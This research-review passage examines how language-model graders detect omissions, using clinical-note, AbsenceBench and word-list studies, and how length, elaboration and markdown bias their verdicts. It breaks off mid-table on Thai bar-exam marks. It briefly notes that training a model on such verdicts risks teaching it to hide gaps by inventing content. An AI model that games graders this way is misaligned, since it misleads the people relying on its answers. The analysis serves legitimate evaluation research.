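A grader may correctly rate an answer incomplete but misidentify what is missing. DeLucia and colleagues compared the grader's reasons with the clinicians' in 8,725 cases where both rated an answer incomplete. The grader fully identified the clinicians' concern in only 24.6% of these cases. The reasons partly overlapped in 45.2% and did not overlap at all in 30.2%.

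One of these answers was about lifting weights during pregnancy. The clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen. The grader flagged missing advice on when to stop exercising and on conditions, such as pre-eclampsia, that make exercise unsafe. Both criticisms are sensible, but a system that rewrote the answer from the grader's comments would leave out the warning the clinician wanted.

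GPT-5 Mini, one of the graders under test, compared the reasons, guided by a few examples that two of the researchers had labelled. The method was lenient in that a grader still counted as fully matching if it listed the clinician's concern among many others. The 24.6% is also hard to judge without knowing how often two clinicians would name the same gap. That may not be very often, since ten clinicians in a study that Fox and colleagues cite agreed only modestly with one another on whether an automated grader's flags were genuine.

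When a grader flagged an answer that clinicians considered complete, the item it marked as missing was usually one they regarded as optional (50% to 81% of cases, depending on the rubric). When it passed an incomplete answer, its explanation usually didn't mention the gap (49% to 77%). With the three-point scale, few-shot examples reduced the share of missed cases in which the explanation didn't mention the gap from 77% to 50%, but the share in which it mentioned the gap and dismissed it as minor grew by 27 percentage points.

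### Evidence that points the other way

Some earlier results look much better. DeLucia and colleagues cite work by Diekmann and colleagues in which OpenBioLLM agreed with human annotators 89% of the time on whether medical answers were missing content. But raw agreement depends heavily on how many answers are complete. If nine in ten are complete, a grader that marks every answer complete will agree with people 90% of the time.

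The newer study tests this indirectly, because it used the same model and the same question. Without examples, OpenBioLLM detected 1% of the incomplete answers in each dataset. Yet its raw agreement with the labels works out at about 66% on MedExpert and 24% on HealthBench, because far more of the MedExpert answers were complete. A high share of complete answers could plausibly explain the 89% too, but confirming this would require knowing that share in Diekmann's data.

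A second result contradicts the asymmetry. In a study of mental-health chatbots by Hussain and colleagues, models had higher F1 scores for omissions than for invented content. Fox and colleagues attribute this to differences in task and metric. The metric alone could produce the gap, because F1 depends on how common each fault is. If half of the answers have omissions and a tenth have inventions, a grader that detects 50% of both, with a 20% false-alarm rate for each, will have an F1 of 0.59 for omissions and 0.30 for inventions. Nobody has shown that this is what happened, and graders may really do better on omissions in some settings.

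People miss omissions too, though perhaps not more often than they miss other errors. Fox and colleagues describe an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted patient messages containing planted errors. The physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions, and about the same share of the factual errors. Fox and colleagues also cite studies in which people caught more omissions. Clinicians who had the source document beside them found about half, and twelve radiologists found 62% on average in an easier task, where the missing words were apparent from the report itself.

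These figures suggest that the asymmetry is specific to model graders. The comparison is loose, because the tasks differ and Fox and colleagues did not test people on their own notes. It also gives little reason to think that a quick human read would catch what a grader misses, especially if the reader has only the finished text.

### How far the finding extends

Nearly all of this evidence comes from English-language medical text. A test outside medicine gave similar results, but its task is narrow. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models answer keys to review, each listing the words that fit a given meaning. Some keys were correct, some had two wrong words added, and some had two right words removed. The models had to name any words to delete or add.

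| Reviewing model | Added wrong words caught | Removed right words recovered | Words added to each correct key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 10% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86% | 15% | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86% | 38% | 5.5 |

The largest model recovered more of the missing words, but it also proposed far more additions to answer keys that needed none. Some of those additions may have been valid, because the correct answers came from WordNet, a dictionary database that lacks some synonyms.

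Chen and colleagues removed that doubt by repeating the test with GPT-5.1 and lists of 15 words, using rules such as "contains a double letter". The model could see all the candidates and only had to check each one. It caught 94% of the wrong words and recovered 64% of the missing ones, a much smaller difference. But it also proposed changes to many correct keys. With the rate of those false alarms subtracted, the paper's results table gives a margin of 0.30 for wrong words and 0.09 for missing ones, and the 0.09 could be due to chance. (The paper's text gives 0.28 and 0.04.) The subtraction is rough, because adding some word to a correct key is easier than finding the right missing one. Naming a missing word is also harder than lowering a score, so these percentages can't be used as an ordinary grader's detection rate.

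Researchers have paid relatively little attention to omissions. In a quick search of the papers from ACL 2025, a leading conference on language technology, Reiter found 96 that mentioned hallucination, meaning invented content, and none that mentioned omission. He points to reports of serious omissions in translation, summaries, weather forecasts, code and law, and says he does not know how well language models can assess them.

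The evidence that graders miss omissions is therefore strong for clinical notes, where the weakness appeared in two model families, and good for a related weakness in medical chatbot answers. The word-list results make it unlikely that the problem is confined to medicine, but they do not show how large it is for a research report, a contract or a code review, where the required content is less clear and the text may be much longer. The medical figures are a reason to test graders on those texts, but the expected detection rate should come from that test.

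## Why missing content is hard for a model to notice

There are three main explanations for why graders catch added content much more often than missing content. Language models may have trouble representing a gap at all, which would call for a different model. Finding a gap may take a search that graders don't carry out, which would call for a different task. Or graders and testers may disagree about what the answer needed, which would call for a clearer standard. All three explanations could be true at once.

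### A gap gives attention nothing to match

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which relate the parts of a text to one another through a process called attention. The model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes three lists of numbers for each one. The query describes what would be relevant to that token, the key describes what the token offers to others, and the value carries the information itself. The model then does three things for each token:

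1. It compares the token's query with the keys of the tokens available to it, which gives a match score for each.
2. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.
3. It adds up the values in proportion to those weights and passes the result on.

For a query q, the weight on token j is:

weight = exp(q·kⱼ ÷ √d) ÷ Σₘ exp(q·kₘ ÷ √d)

Here kⱼ is the key of token j, d is the number of entries in each key, and the sum runs over all the available tokens.

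Suppose a clinical note has three lines, and treat each line as one token. A query about a penicillin allergy has a scaled score of 4 against the allergy line and 0 against the other two, so the allergy line gets 96% of the weight. If someone deletes that line, the other two get 50% each. The weights still add up to 1, and no token in the note has a key that means "allergy not recorded", so the model receives a blend of two irrelevant lines.

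A model could in principle still learn to detect the gap, because an even spread of attention weights differs from a sharp match. But the signal is weaker, and it arises only if something prompts a query about allergies.

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) proposed this explanation in *AbsenceBench* after testing 14 models on a deliberately simple task. Each model received an original text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, and had to list exactly what was missing. The 4,302 texts were poems, number sequences and code changes from GitHub, and full prompts averaged about 5,000 tokens. A short program could solve every case by comparing the two versions.

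The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning on, had an average F1 of 71.2%. It scored 95.4% on number sequences and 87.3% on poems, but only 30.9% on code changes, where no model exceeded 40%. The team also tested three models on finding inserted lines, and repeated the omission test with a "missing line" marker at each gap.

| F1 (%) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 mini | Llama 4 Maverick |
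|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, lines removed | 73.5 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| Poems, lines removed and gaps marked | 87.4 | 50.4 | 60.7 |
| Poems, lines inserted | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| Code, lines removed | 35.7 | 31.3 | 29.0 |
| Code, lines removed and gaps marked | 64.9 | 46.8 | 46.8 |
| Code, lines inserted | 97.1 | 92.1 | 86.2 |

On average, F1 was 56.9 points lower for removed lines than for inserted ones. But the insertion test was also easier because the inserted lines were about Harry Potter characters and the prompt told the model to expect that. The model could spot most of them without looking at the original, whereas removing a line of verse leaves two ordinary lines next to each other. Inserting lines by the same poet would have been a fairer comparison.

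The order of the two texts may also have mattered. Most language models can attend only to earlier tokens, and AbsenceBench put the original first. A model could therefore compare an inserted line with the original as it processed that line. But it processed a removed line before reaching the edited copy, so it had to attend back to that line later to notice the removal. Putting the edited copy first would show how much the order matters.

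The main evidence for the attention explanation is that the models detected gaps better when the gaps were marked. Across the three models and two kinds of marker (the other was a row of underscores), marking the gaps raised F1 by an average of 35.7% in relative terms, or about 16 percentage points. We would expect this if gaps are hard to detect because they have no key, since a marker supplies one.

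However, the marker also shows how many gaps there are and where, so the model only has to find the same place in the original and copy the line. Telling the model how many lines were missing, but not where, would help separate these effects. Even with the better marker, GPT-4.1 mini averaged only 52.1%, so a missing key can't be the whole problem. It also doesn't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 91.4% on number sequences but 35.7% on code, since gaps lack keys in both. Fu and colleagues call the explanation an initial hypothesis and did not examine attention inside the models. Markers can't solve the problem in practice because, as Fox and colleagues point out, no one tells a real grader where the gap is.

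Models generally did worse when fewer lines were missing. This is a concern for grading, where an otherwise good answer may lack a single item. Some of this decline may come from how F1 is calculated. Suppose a model recovers 70% of the missing lines and always lists five lines that aren't missing. Its F1 is 0.78 when 50 lines are missing and 0.64 when 10 are, although it finds the same share of them in both cases.

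The AbsenceBench models are several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models perform. The benchmark's website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still showed 14 models and the same top score in June 2026. A newer study, *Load-Bearing Context* (2026), found a related weakness in models solving linguistic puzzles rather than grading. Researchers removed one example that the intended solution required and told the models to abstain if they had too little information. The models almost never abstained, but their scores fell only slightly, so they may have been able to solve some of the puzzles without the missing example.

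### A reviewer can check only what it can name

Chen and colleagues locate the difficulty in the act of reviewing rather than in the design of the model. They imagine an ideal reviewer that can name any item and learn with certainty whether it belongs in the answer. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Every wrong item is written in the answer, so the reviewer can name it, and a single question exposes it.
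2. A missing item is not written there, so the reviewer has to think of it before asking about it.
3. The reviewer can't ask about everything that might be missing, and has no count or list of what the answer should contain.
4. Two possible standards may agree on everything in the answer and differ only on something outside it. Unless the reviewer happens to name an item on which they differ, its questions get the same replies under both standards. It therefore can't establish that the answer is complete.

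Suppose a model lists four things to bring to a visa appointment: a passport, a photograph, a bank statement and a library card. Checking whether each item is required shows that the library card should be removed. The embassy may also require proof of address, but checking the four listed items would not reveal that it is missing.

Reviewing what is written makes an answer more accurate but no more complete. If an answer contains eight of ten required items and two wrong ones, a perfect check removes the wrong ones and raises precision from 0.8 to 1. The answer still has only eight of the ten required items, and repeating the check doesn't add the missing two.

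Chen and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a system that wrote school test questions with answer keys. Over successive rounds of self-review, the keys had fewer wrongly included answers but more missing ones. Under the argument, the number of missing answers should not change, so the rise suggests that the review was also deleting valid ones. This is weak evidence, because the errors were classified by an automated grader that confirmed only 25% of its verdicts when it rechecked fill-in questions it had marked as failing.

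The paper stresses that its argument applies to people as well as machines. It shows only that a reviewer can't be certain nothing is missing, so a reviewer might still notice particular gaps. The argument therefore can't by itself explain why model graders do so much worse on omissions than on errors, when physicians reviewing draft messages caught both about equally often. Experience may be part of the explanation, since a physician who expects to see an allergy status can notice when it is absent. A model may have learned just as well that notes should record allergies, but asking it for an overall score doesn't make it check whether they do.

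The argument is also weaker when the grader has the source material. In the clinical-note tests, the transcript contained every required fact, so the grader did not have to think of possible omissions unaided. The difficulty there may be the number of facts to check. The lists for those tests averaged between about 25 and 33 core facts, depending on the set of consultations, and a grader that returns a score immediately has little opportunity to check each one. The argument applies better to medical chatbot answers, because they have no source document.

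Chen and colleagues' planted-error test shows that a model can fail to notice missing content even when it has the candidates in view. In the letter-rule version, GPT-5.1 was given every candidate word, but in the synonym version it had to generate missing words itself. Net detection is the rate at which it corrected planted errors minus the rate at which it made the same kind of change to correct answer keys.

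| Task | Planted error | Corrected | Same kind of change to correct keys | Net detection (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter rules | Wrong words added | 94.3% | 64.0% | 0.30 (0.22 to 0.40) |
| Letter rules | Right words removed | 63.6% | 54.4% | 0.09 (−0.01 to 0.20) |
| Synonyms | Wrong words added | 85.8% | 65.4% | 0.20 (0.13 to 0.27) |
| Synonyms | Right words removed | 56.9% | 84.2% | −0.27 (−0.34 to −0.21) |

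Net detection was clearly above zero only for wrong words. The negative result for synonyms is harder to interpret because any addition to a correct key counted as a false alarm, even if it was a valid synonym missing from the reference dictionary.

When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 about one word at a time, it applied the letter rules with an F1 of 0.93. It had the candidates and could judge most of them correctly, but did not do so reliably when reviewing a whole key. This supports a broader version of the search explanation, in which a grader may fail to think of the missing item, or may have it available and still not check it.

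### Disagreement about what the answer needed

Some apparent misses may be disagreements about whether a fact was required. Graders and clinicians often named different gaps in the same chatbot answer, and two models agreed little better than chance on the importance of clinical facts until Fox and colleagues wrote a rubric. The rubric seems to work for people as well. A clinician with no part in the study used it to grade 12 findings from commercial notes without seeing the existing grades, matching 9 exactly and differing by one grade on the other 3.

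Disagreement about which facts matter doesn't seem to be the main cause of the misses. They are somewhat concentrated among facts of doubtful importance, but even the best of the eight basic graders did poorly on critical facts, and few clinicians would regard most of those as optional. Fox and colleagues also had a physician examine ten notes on which this grader and their fact-by-fact method reached opposite conclusions. The physician agreed with the fact-by-fact method on all ten. The sample is small and the physician was an author of the study, but the result suggests that many of the grader's apparent mistakes were real.

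Models also had trouble with two tests whose standards are beyond dispute, so disagreement about the standard can't be the whole explanation. In AbsenceBench the original text settles what is missing, and in the letter-rule test a word either contains a double letter or it doesn't. Disagreement probably matters more for open-ended advice, where even experts may want different things, than for a note that can be checked against a transcript.

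### What each explanation predicts

The explanations differ in what they imply about three common remedies.

| Explanation | More reasoning | Larger models | Explicit lists of required items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Helps if the model writes out what might be missing | Little help, since the mechanism is the same | Some help, though "no match" is still hard to register |
| Search | Helps if the model works through the candidates | Some help, since the model can name more candidates | Large help, especially with a separate check for each item |
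| No agreed standard | Little help | Little help | Helps if people agree on the list |

Reasoning helped only a little in AbsenceBench. When Fu and colleagues tested two models with and without it, reasoning raised the average F1 by 2.7 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 7.6 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and used about 8,000 extra tokens per text. The reasoning was often several times as long as the document, and the team suspects that models were rewriting the original to find the gaps. On Chen and colleagues' letter-rule task, reasoning brought GPT-5.1 close to perfect when it had to write the lists itself. Both results fit the search explanation, but they also fit the attention explanation, because a model that writes out a missing item creates tokens for it to attend to. Neither task shows whether reasoning helps when people disagree about the standard.

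The evidence that larger and newer models do better is mixed. GPT-4.1 averaged 49.3% on AbsenceBench and its smaller version 35.5%, but Qwen3-235B scored 23.1% and the much smaller QwQ-32B scored 40.5%. In Chen and colleagues' synonym test, the largest Qwen2.5 model found more of the missing words than the smaller ones, but it also proposed far more unnecessary words. This roughly fits the search explanation if larger models can name more candidates but are not much better at picking the right ones.

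Newer models are not always more thorough. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) tested twelve models as reviewers of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. It measured precision and recall (the share of the benchmark's points that a model raised). The Claude Opus models had precision of 71–76% but recall of only 38–39%. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, precision rose from 88.9% to 93.8% while recall fell from 32.3% to 26.6%, so a newer model can become more selective instead of finding more problems. These figures cover criticisms of every kind, so they are not detection rates for omissions.

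The evidence is strongest for giving the grader an explicit list and having it check each item separately. The fact-by-fact method that Fox and colleagues designed did better on omissions than their ordinary graders. Giving the grader a list of facts produced about a third of that improvement, and requiring a separate verdict on each fact produced the rest. This may explain why AbsenceBench was so hard. The original text served as a complete list, but the models had to compare all of it with the copy at once. The search explanation accounts most directly for the benefit of separate verdicts, because they force the grader to carry out every check. The attention explanation also remains possible, since a question about one fact may prompt the query that an open question about the whole note does not.

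## Length, fluency and the appearance of coverage

An open question about a whole answer doesn't make a grader check every required item, so the grade may depend on features that usually go with completeness, most obviously length. Longer answers have room for more of what the task requires, and in some collections they are better. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that longer summaries tended to have higher scores in SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries that people had scored for quality.

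A preference for length can therefore work quite well on average. Suppose that 70% of the long answers to some question are complete, against 40% of the short ones. If a grader compares a long answer with a short one and exactly one of them is complete, it will be the long one 78% of the time:

0.7 × 0.6 ÷ (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 0.78

Choosing the longer answer would identify the complete one in nearly four cases out of five. It would fail whenever the incomplete answer was longer, and a hurried human reader is likely to get those cases wrong too. Length bias is only the part of the preference for longer answers that quality doesn't justify, so measuring it requires separating that part from the rest.

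### Padded lists and length-controlled win rates

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested graders for length bias using 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 reword the list items without adding information, then put the reworded items in front of the originals, so a five-item list became a ten-item list that made the same five points. A grader failed if it preferred the padded version. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers, and GPT-4 failed on two. Anyone who read the whole list would notice the repetition, so GPT-4's result doesn't show that it would have resisted subtler padding.

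Length also distorted rankings of models. AlpacaEval, a popular benchmark, ranks models by how often a grader prefers their answers to those of a baseline model. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois and colleagues (2024) showed that just telling a model to write more or less could change its win rate a good deal. When they told the baseline model, a version of GPT-4, to give as much detail as possible, its answers beat its ordinary ones about 64% of the time. When they told it to be concise, its answers won only about 23% of the time.

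Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. It fits a logistic regression to the grader's verdicts. For model m, the baseline (marked 0) and an instruction x, the probability that m wins is:

P(m wins on x) = σ[(θₘ − θ₀) + φₘ × tanh(ΔL ÷ s) + (ψₘ − ψ₀) × γₓ]

The function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. The three terms inside it are:

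- **Model:** θₘ − θ₀ is how much the grader favours m over the baseline in general, once the regression has accounted for the other two terms.
- **Length:** ΔL is the length of m's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of those differences. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1, so extra words matter less when an answer is already much longer. The coefficient φₘ measures how strongly length affects the verdict.
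- **Instruction:** γₓ is the difficulty of the instruction, and ψₘ − ψ₀ measures how differently the two models cope with difficulty.

To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all the instructions.

Suppose that for one instruction the model term is 0.2, the instruction term is 0.1 and φₘ is 0.8. The model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and tanh(1) is 0.76.

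With the length term: σ(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.76 + 0.1) = σ(0.91) = 0.71

Without it: σ(0.2 + 0.1) = σ(0.3) = 0.57

The model still comes out ahead, but most of its apparent lead came from writing more. Across many models, the length correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, where people vote, from 0.94 to 0.98. Much of what it removed was therefore probably bias, at least for ranking models.

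The regression has no term for content, so it can't identify which of two answers omits something the user needed. Suppose two answers about what to bring to a visa appointment are both 120 words long. One lists everything the embassy requires, while the other omits proof of address and gives advice on parking instead. The length term is zero because the lengths are equal, so the correction changes nothing.

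Correcting for length can also remove credit that an answer earned by being complete. Suppose an answer is 15 words longer because it mentions proof of address, and the grader prefers it because of that mention. The regression may attribute part of the preference to the extra words and remove it. Length control makes it harder to raise a leaderboard score by writing more, but a team that needs to find incomplete answers has to check their content separately.

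### Why current measurements disagree

Three studies from 2026 report quite different results on length bias. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 graders from nine providers on MT-Bench and calculated the correlation between each grader's verdicts and the difference in length between the two answers. It was below 0.011 for every grader, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They conclude that length bias has become a much smaller practical concern over the past two generations of models, but warn against generalising because they used a single comparison prompt and suppressed the models' reasoning.

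Xu and colleagues found that some of their fifteen graders strongly favored answers with authoritative-sounding clauses that added no content. They assembled answers to factual questions from a bank of true and false statements, so they knew how good each answer was, and added the clauses to some answers regardless of accuracy. In five cheaper graders, the coefficient for the added clauses ranged from +0.98 to +1.78. At +1.78, a grader comparing two equally accurate answers would pick the one with the added clauses about 86% of the time, if order had no effect.

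The paper's results don't fully support its claim that the bias is absent in frontier graders. Among the nine graders it describes as frontier or near-neutral, the coefficients ranged from −0.50 to +0.63. A grader with a coefficient of +0.63 would still pick the elaborated answer 65% of the time, and most of the nine judged only one to three sets of answers. The results do show that the bias did little damage in this group. Seven of the nine found all five of the best answers in each set without correction, whereas the most biased grader, Llama-3.1-8B, found only half.

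The third study, *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), compared short answers with padded versions. Three of its five graders preferred the padded versions, one was neutral and one slightly preferred the short answers.

Some graders appear in more than one study. The three measures use different scales, so only their signs and rough sizes are comparable.

| Grader | Correlation with length, MT-Bench | Coefficient for empty elaboration | Net preference for longer answers, padded pairs |
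|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.010 | +0.98 | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.003 | +0.46 | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.003 | +0.38 | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.003 | +0.22 | +0.40 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.007 | −0.50 | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001 | not tested | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.001 | not tested | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.003 | not tested | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.004 | not tested | −0.12 |

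GPT-4o-mini's judgments on MT-Bench have almost no correlation with answer length, but in a separate test by Xu and colleagues, it chose the elaborated answer in every pair where both answers had equal content. Since the model is the same, the difference in results must come largely from the tests.

One difference between the studies is how similar the paired answers are. MT-Bench pairs come from different models and often differ clearly in quality, so few decisions are close enough for a preference for length to change them. The other two studies hold the content roughly equal, which leaves little besides length to affect the verdict. An omission test is closer to these two studies, because the incomplete answer matches the complete one in nearly everything else.

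Xu and colleagues found that graders marked answers down for obvious filler but rewarded elaboration that sounded substantial. Ordinary answers contain both, along with useful detail, and their effects on the grade may partly cancel out.

A grader's preference for length means little without knowing how often the longer answer is better according to human labels, so a correlation of zero is also the wrong target. If the better answer is usually the longer one, an accurate grader will favour longer answers, and one that doesn't may be undervaluing them. A grader can also be biased towards length even when it usually picks the shorter answer. In one adversarial subset of LLMBar, a benchmark of answer pairs with human-checked labels, the longer answer was correct in just 13% of pairs but GPT-4o-mini chose it in 40%, which is a strong bias towards length. In the ordinary pairs, the longer answer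 was correct 56% of the time and GPT-4o-mini chose it 55% of the time, which suggests almost no bias.

The MT-Bench correlations are also surprisingly similar. With 2,391 pairs, chance would typically move a correlation about 0.02 (1 ÷ √2,391) away from its true value, yet all 21 values lie between 0.0004 and 0.0103. The graders judged the same pairs, so their results should resemble one another, but probably not this closely. Norman and colleagues plan to release the individual verdicts, and the figure is worth recalculating from them before relying on it.

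### Padded answers and truncated answers

Soumik's study is useful mainly because it made answers longer in one test and less complete in another. For the padding test, Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote 50 short answers to make them longer without adding facts. The average length rose from 64 words to 178. In 16 pairs, the rewrite was shorter than the original, so Soumik scored each verdict by which answer was actually longer.

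The score is the share of pairs in which the grader chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. Llama's +0.44 means it chose the longer answer in 22 more pairs than the shorter one. Claude Sonnet 4's −0.12 means it chose the shorter answer in only six more pairs, which could easily be chance. More elaborate grading prompts did not consistently reduce the preference for length.

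For the truncation test, Soumik took 25 thorough answers averaging 485 words and cut each to about 40% of its length, always at the end of a sentence. With the basic prompt, Llama chose the complete answer in 88% of pairs, and the other four graders did so in 96% to 100%. Soumik concludes that all five graders can recognise completeness when the more complete answer is also the longer one.

A grader that merely preferred longer text would have scored 100% on the truncation test, which weakens the result. For the three graders that favoured padded answers, the test can't show whether they were responding to content or to length. It gives stronger evidence that GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 respond to content, because they preferred the complete answers but did not favour the padded ones.

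Even for those two, noticing a truncated answer is much easier than noticing one missing fact. The cut removed about 300 words and may have left an answer that introduces five steps but stops after two. The grader also saw both versions together, so it could compare the cut answer with the missing material. Deleting a single fact from the middle of a text leaves the opening, the ending and nearly all the content in place. The best basic design in the clinical-note tests by Fox and colleagues, which scored each version separately, gave the incomplete note a lower score in only 43% of pairs. A good result on truncated answers is therefore weak evidence that a grader will notice omissions of the size that usually matter.

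A tester could connect the two cases by removing 60% of the answer, then 30%, then 10%, then one required item. Replacing the removed text with the same number of harmless words would keep the length constant. The tester could then see how much has to be missing before the grader prefers the complete answer.

### Why comparisons alone can't reveal the bias

It may seem that enough verdicts would eventually show how much a grader favours length. Xu and colleagues prove that they can't if each answer has its own unknown quality and a fixed length. Let x be 1 for an elaborated answer and 0 for a terse one, and let c be the grader's bias towards elaboration. The comparisons depend only on each answer's apparent quality:

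apparent quality = true quality + c × x

Now raise the true quality of every elaborated answer by some amount δ and lower the bias by the same amount. The apparent quality doesn't change:

(true quality + δx) + (c − δ)x = true quality + cx

Three answers are enough to show the consequence.

| Answer | Elaborated? | Apparent quality | True quality if c = 0 | True quality if c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
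| P | Yes | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Q | Yes | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| R | No | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Q is better than R if the grader has no bias, but R is better if c is 1. Both accounts predict the same result for every comparison, so no number of comparisons can show which is correct. In statistical terms, c is not identified. Xu and colleagues confirmed this on real verdicts, where 26 times as many comparisons provided no information about c.

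Any correction must therefore assume something, usually that true quality is unrelated to length, and so it treats any apparent quality that correlates with length as bias. This works when the extra text adds nothing of value. With the correction, the share of the best answers found by the five cheaper, biased graders rose by 20 to 32 percentage points. But on SummEval, where longer summaries tended to be better, the share fell from 52% to 43%. In simulations, the correction began to do harm once the correlation between quality and elaboration passed a threshold between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the set-up.

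The regression by Dubois and colleagues avoids the strict version of this problem. It gives each model one overall quality level, while the length of the model's answers varies across instructions, so the data can determine the length coefficient φₘ. Interpreting φₘ as bias still requires assuming that a model doesn't write more on the questions where it has more to contribute. If it does, φₘ will include some real quality.

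Xu and colleagues got the missing information from a better-designed test. They wrote a terse and an elaborated version of the same content and had the grader compare the two. Both versions have the same true quality, so it cancels out and leaves only the effects of elaboration and order. With four graders and 24 sets of 15 pieces of content, the data gave a definite estimate of c in every set.

To test for omissions in the same way, a tester can write four versions of an answer: complete and short, complete and long, incomplete and short, and incomplete and long. The most important comparison is between the short complete version and the long incomplete one. A grader that prefers the long incomplete version is putting length above coverage, and a test in which the incomplete version is always shorter would never expose this.

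People's judgements can also supply the missing information. Xu and colleagues propose collecting a small number of trusted comparisons and applying the length correction only if the corrected grades agree with them at least as well as the uncorrected grades do. With ten or more trusted comparisons, this rule never wrongly applied the correction in 6,000 trials. Those trials came from 60 sets of answers, so the true error rate could still be as high as 6%. The rule is also cautious, and with 40 trusted comparisons it applied the correction in only 59% of the sets where the extra text was empty.

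### Answers that look complete

An answer of the right length can still give a false impression of coverage. Suppose someone asks for a report on moving a company's files to a new storage provider, including the cost of leaving the old contract. The report has a heading, "Exit costs", followed by one sentence: "Exit costs can be significant and should be reviewed carefully before migration." The sentence is relevant, fluent and true, but it doesn't answer the question.

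A grader using a checklist can miss this gap too. The report would pass the item "discusses exit costs" but fail "states the exit fee, or says that the contract does not give one", because the second item specifies the information the reader needs rather than just a topic. A grader with no checklist has even less reason to check what the text under the heading contains.

Several results suggest that models reward surface features like these. In the test by Xu and colleagues, the clauses that won over GPT-4o-mini every time sounded authoritative but had no content. Soumik compared the same content in plain prose and in markdown, which adds headings, bullet points and bold type. On the same scale as the padding score, the net preference for markdown was between +0.68 and +0.76 for three graders, +0.40 for Llama and +0.10 for GPT-4o. The three highest scores exceeded every length preference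 in the study.

On 30 of the pairs, two people chose the markdown version 57% of the time, while four of the five graders chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The human comparison is weak because one of the two people was the author and the two agreed on only about half the pairs. The graders' preference may also be partly reasonable, since it was generally strongest for maths, coding and factual questions, where structure helps a reader, and weak for creative writing. But both versions had the same content, so headings alone were enough to change the verdict. A direct test would compare an answer with clear headings over empty sections to a complete answer in plain prose.

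*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) identifies a related preference, called informativeness bias, in graders that compare answers to questions about images. An answer is more informative the more it adds to a minimal reply, such as explanations, facts or context, whether or not the additions are correct.

In one example, someone asked for the name of a park in a picture. One answer correctly explained that the name wasn't visible. The other gave a name and claimed that it was carved on a bench. The grader preferred the answer with the invented name, although the same model, when asked the question directly, correctly answered that the picture didn't show one.

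To measure the bias, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o decide, without seeing the image, which answer in each pair was more informative. When GPT-4o was the grader, it agreed with people 85.3% of the time when they had preferred the more informative answer, but only 26.3% of the time when they had preferred the less informative one. A grader's bias is the difference between these two rates, which for GPT-4o is 59 percentage points.

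GPT-4o's overall accuracy was 66.5%. Always picking the more informative answer, without looking at the image, would have scored slightly higher, because people preferred that answer in about 68% of the pairs. Removing the image from GPT-4o's input lowered its accuracy by only one point.

Length explains part of this preference, but equalising it would leave much of the bias in place. When Zou and colleagues kept only pairs of similar length, the bias fell in all four graders they tested, to between 26 and 45.5 points.

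The measure probably overstates the bias somewhat, because it assumes that the two groups of pairs are equally difficult, and the flaw in an impressive but wrong answer may be harder to find. GPT-4o also decided which answers counted as informative, and the results may not carry over to text-only graders. Still, in the park example, the honest answer admits a gap that the dishonest one fills with an invention. Anyone trying to reduce omissions by training a model on such verdicts risks teaching it to hide its gaps by inventing content.

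In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested graders on professional work with a strict form. They entered three models in the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. In the written part, candidates draft a ruling on a set of facts. The researchers' system extracted details such as dates and fees, then assembled the section on formal requirements from prewritten sentences. If the facts suggested a defect in the filing, the ruling stated that the appellant had corrected it on time, unless the case description clearly contradicted this.

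The drafts could therefore have a formal section that looked complete even where the case description lacked the relevant information. All three models did well enough on the multiple-choice part, but none passed the written part, and the model graders' evaluations often differed from those of the official examining committee. Karp and colleagues point to incorrect citations and weak legal argument, which a polished ruling can easily hide. The disagreement shows that a team can't assume expert examiners will accept a ruling because a model grader does. It doesn't establish that form misled the graders, since they could also have disagreed with the committee over legal standards.

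### Noticing an omission and penalising it

A grader may also notice that something is missing and still give a fairly good mark. The clearest example comes from *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), in which three trained examiners and 26 models marked the same 15 essay answers from the Thai bar exam. Each grader received the question, the official marking rules, the official answer and the candidate's answer.

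One question concerned a company director's authority to bind the company. The official answer depended on Section 1023/1 of the Thai commercial code, an exception that protects people who deal with a company in good faith. Three candidates reached the right conclusion on this point but argued from Section 1023 alone and never mentioned the exception. The marks for those three answers, out of 10, were:

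| Answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude 4.6 Opus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
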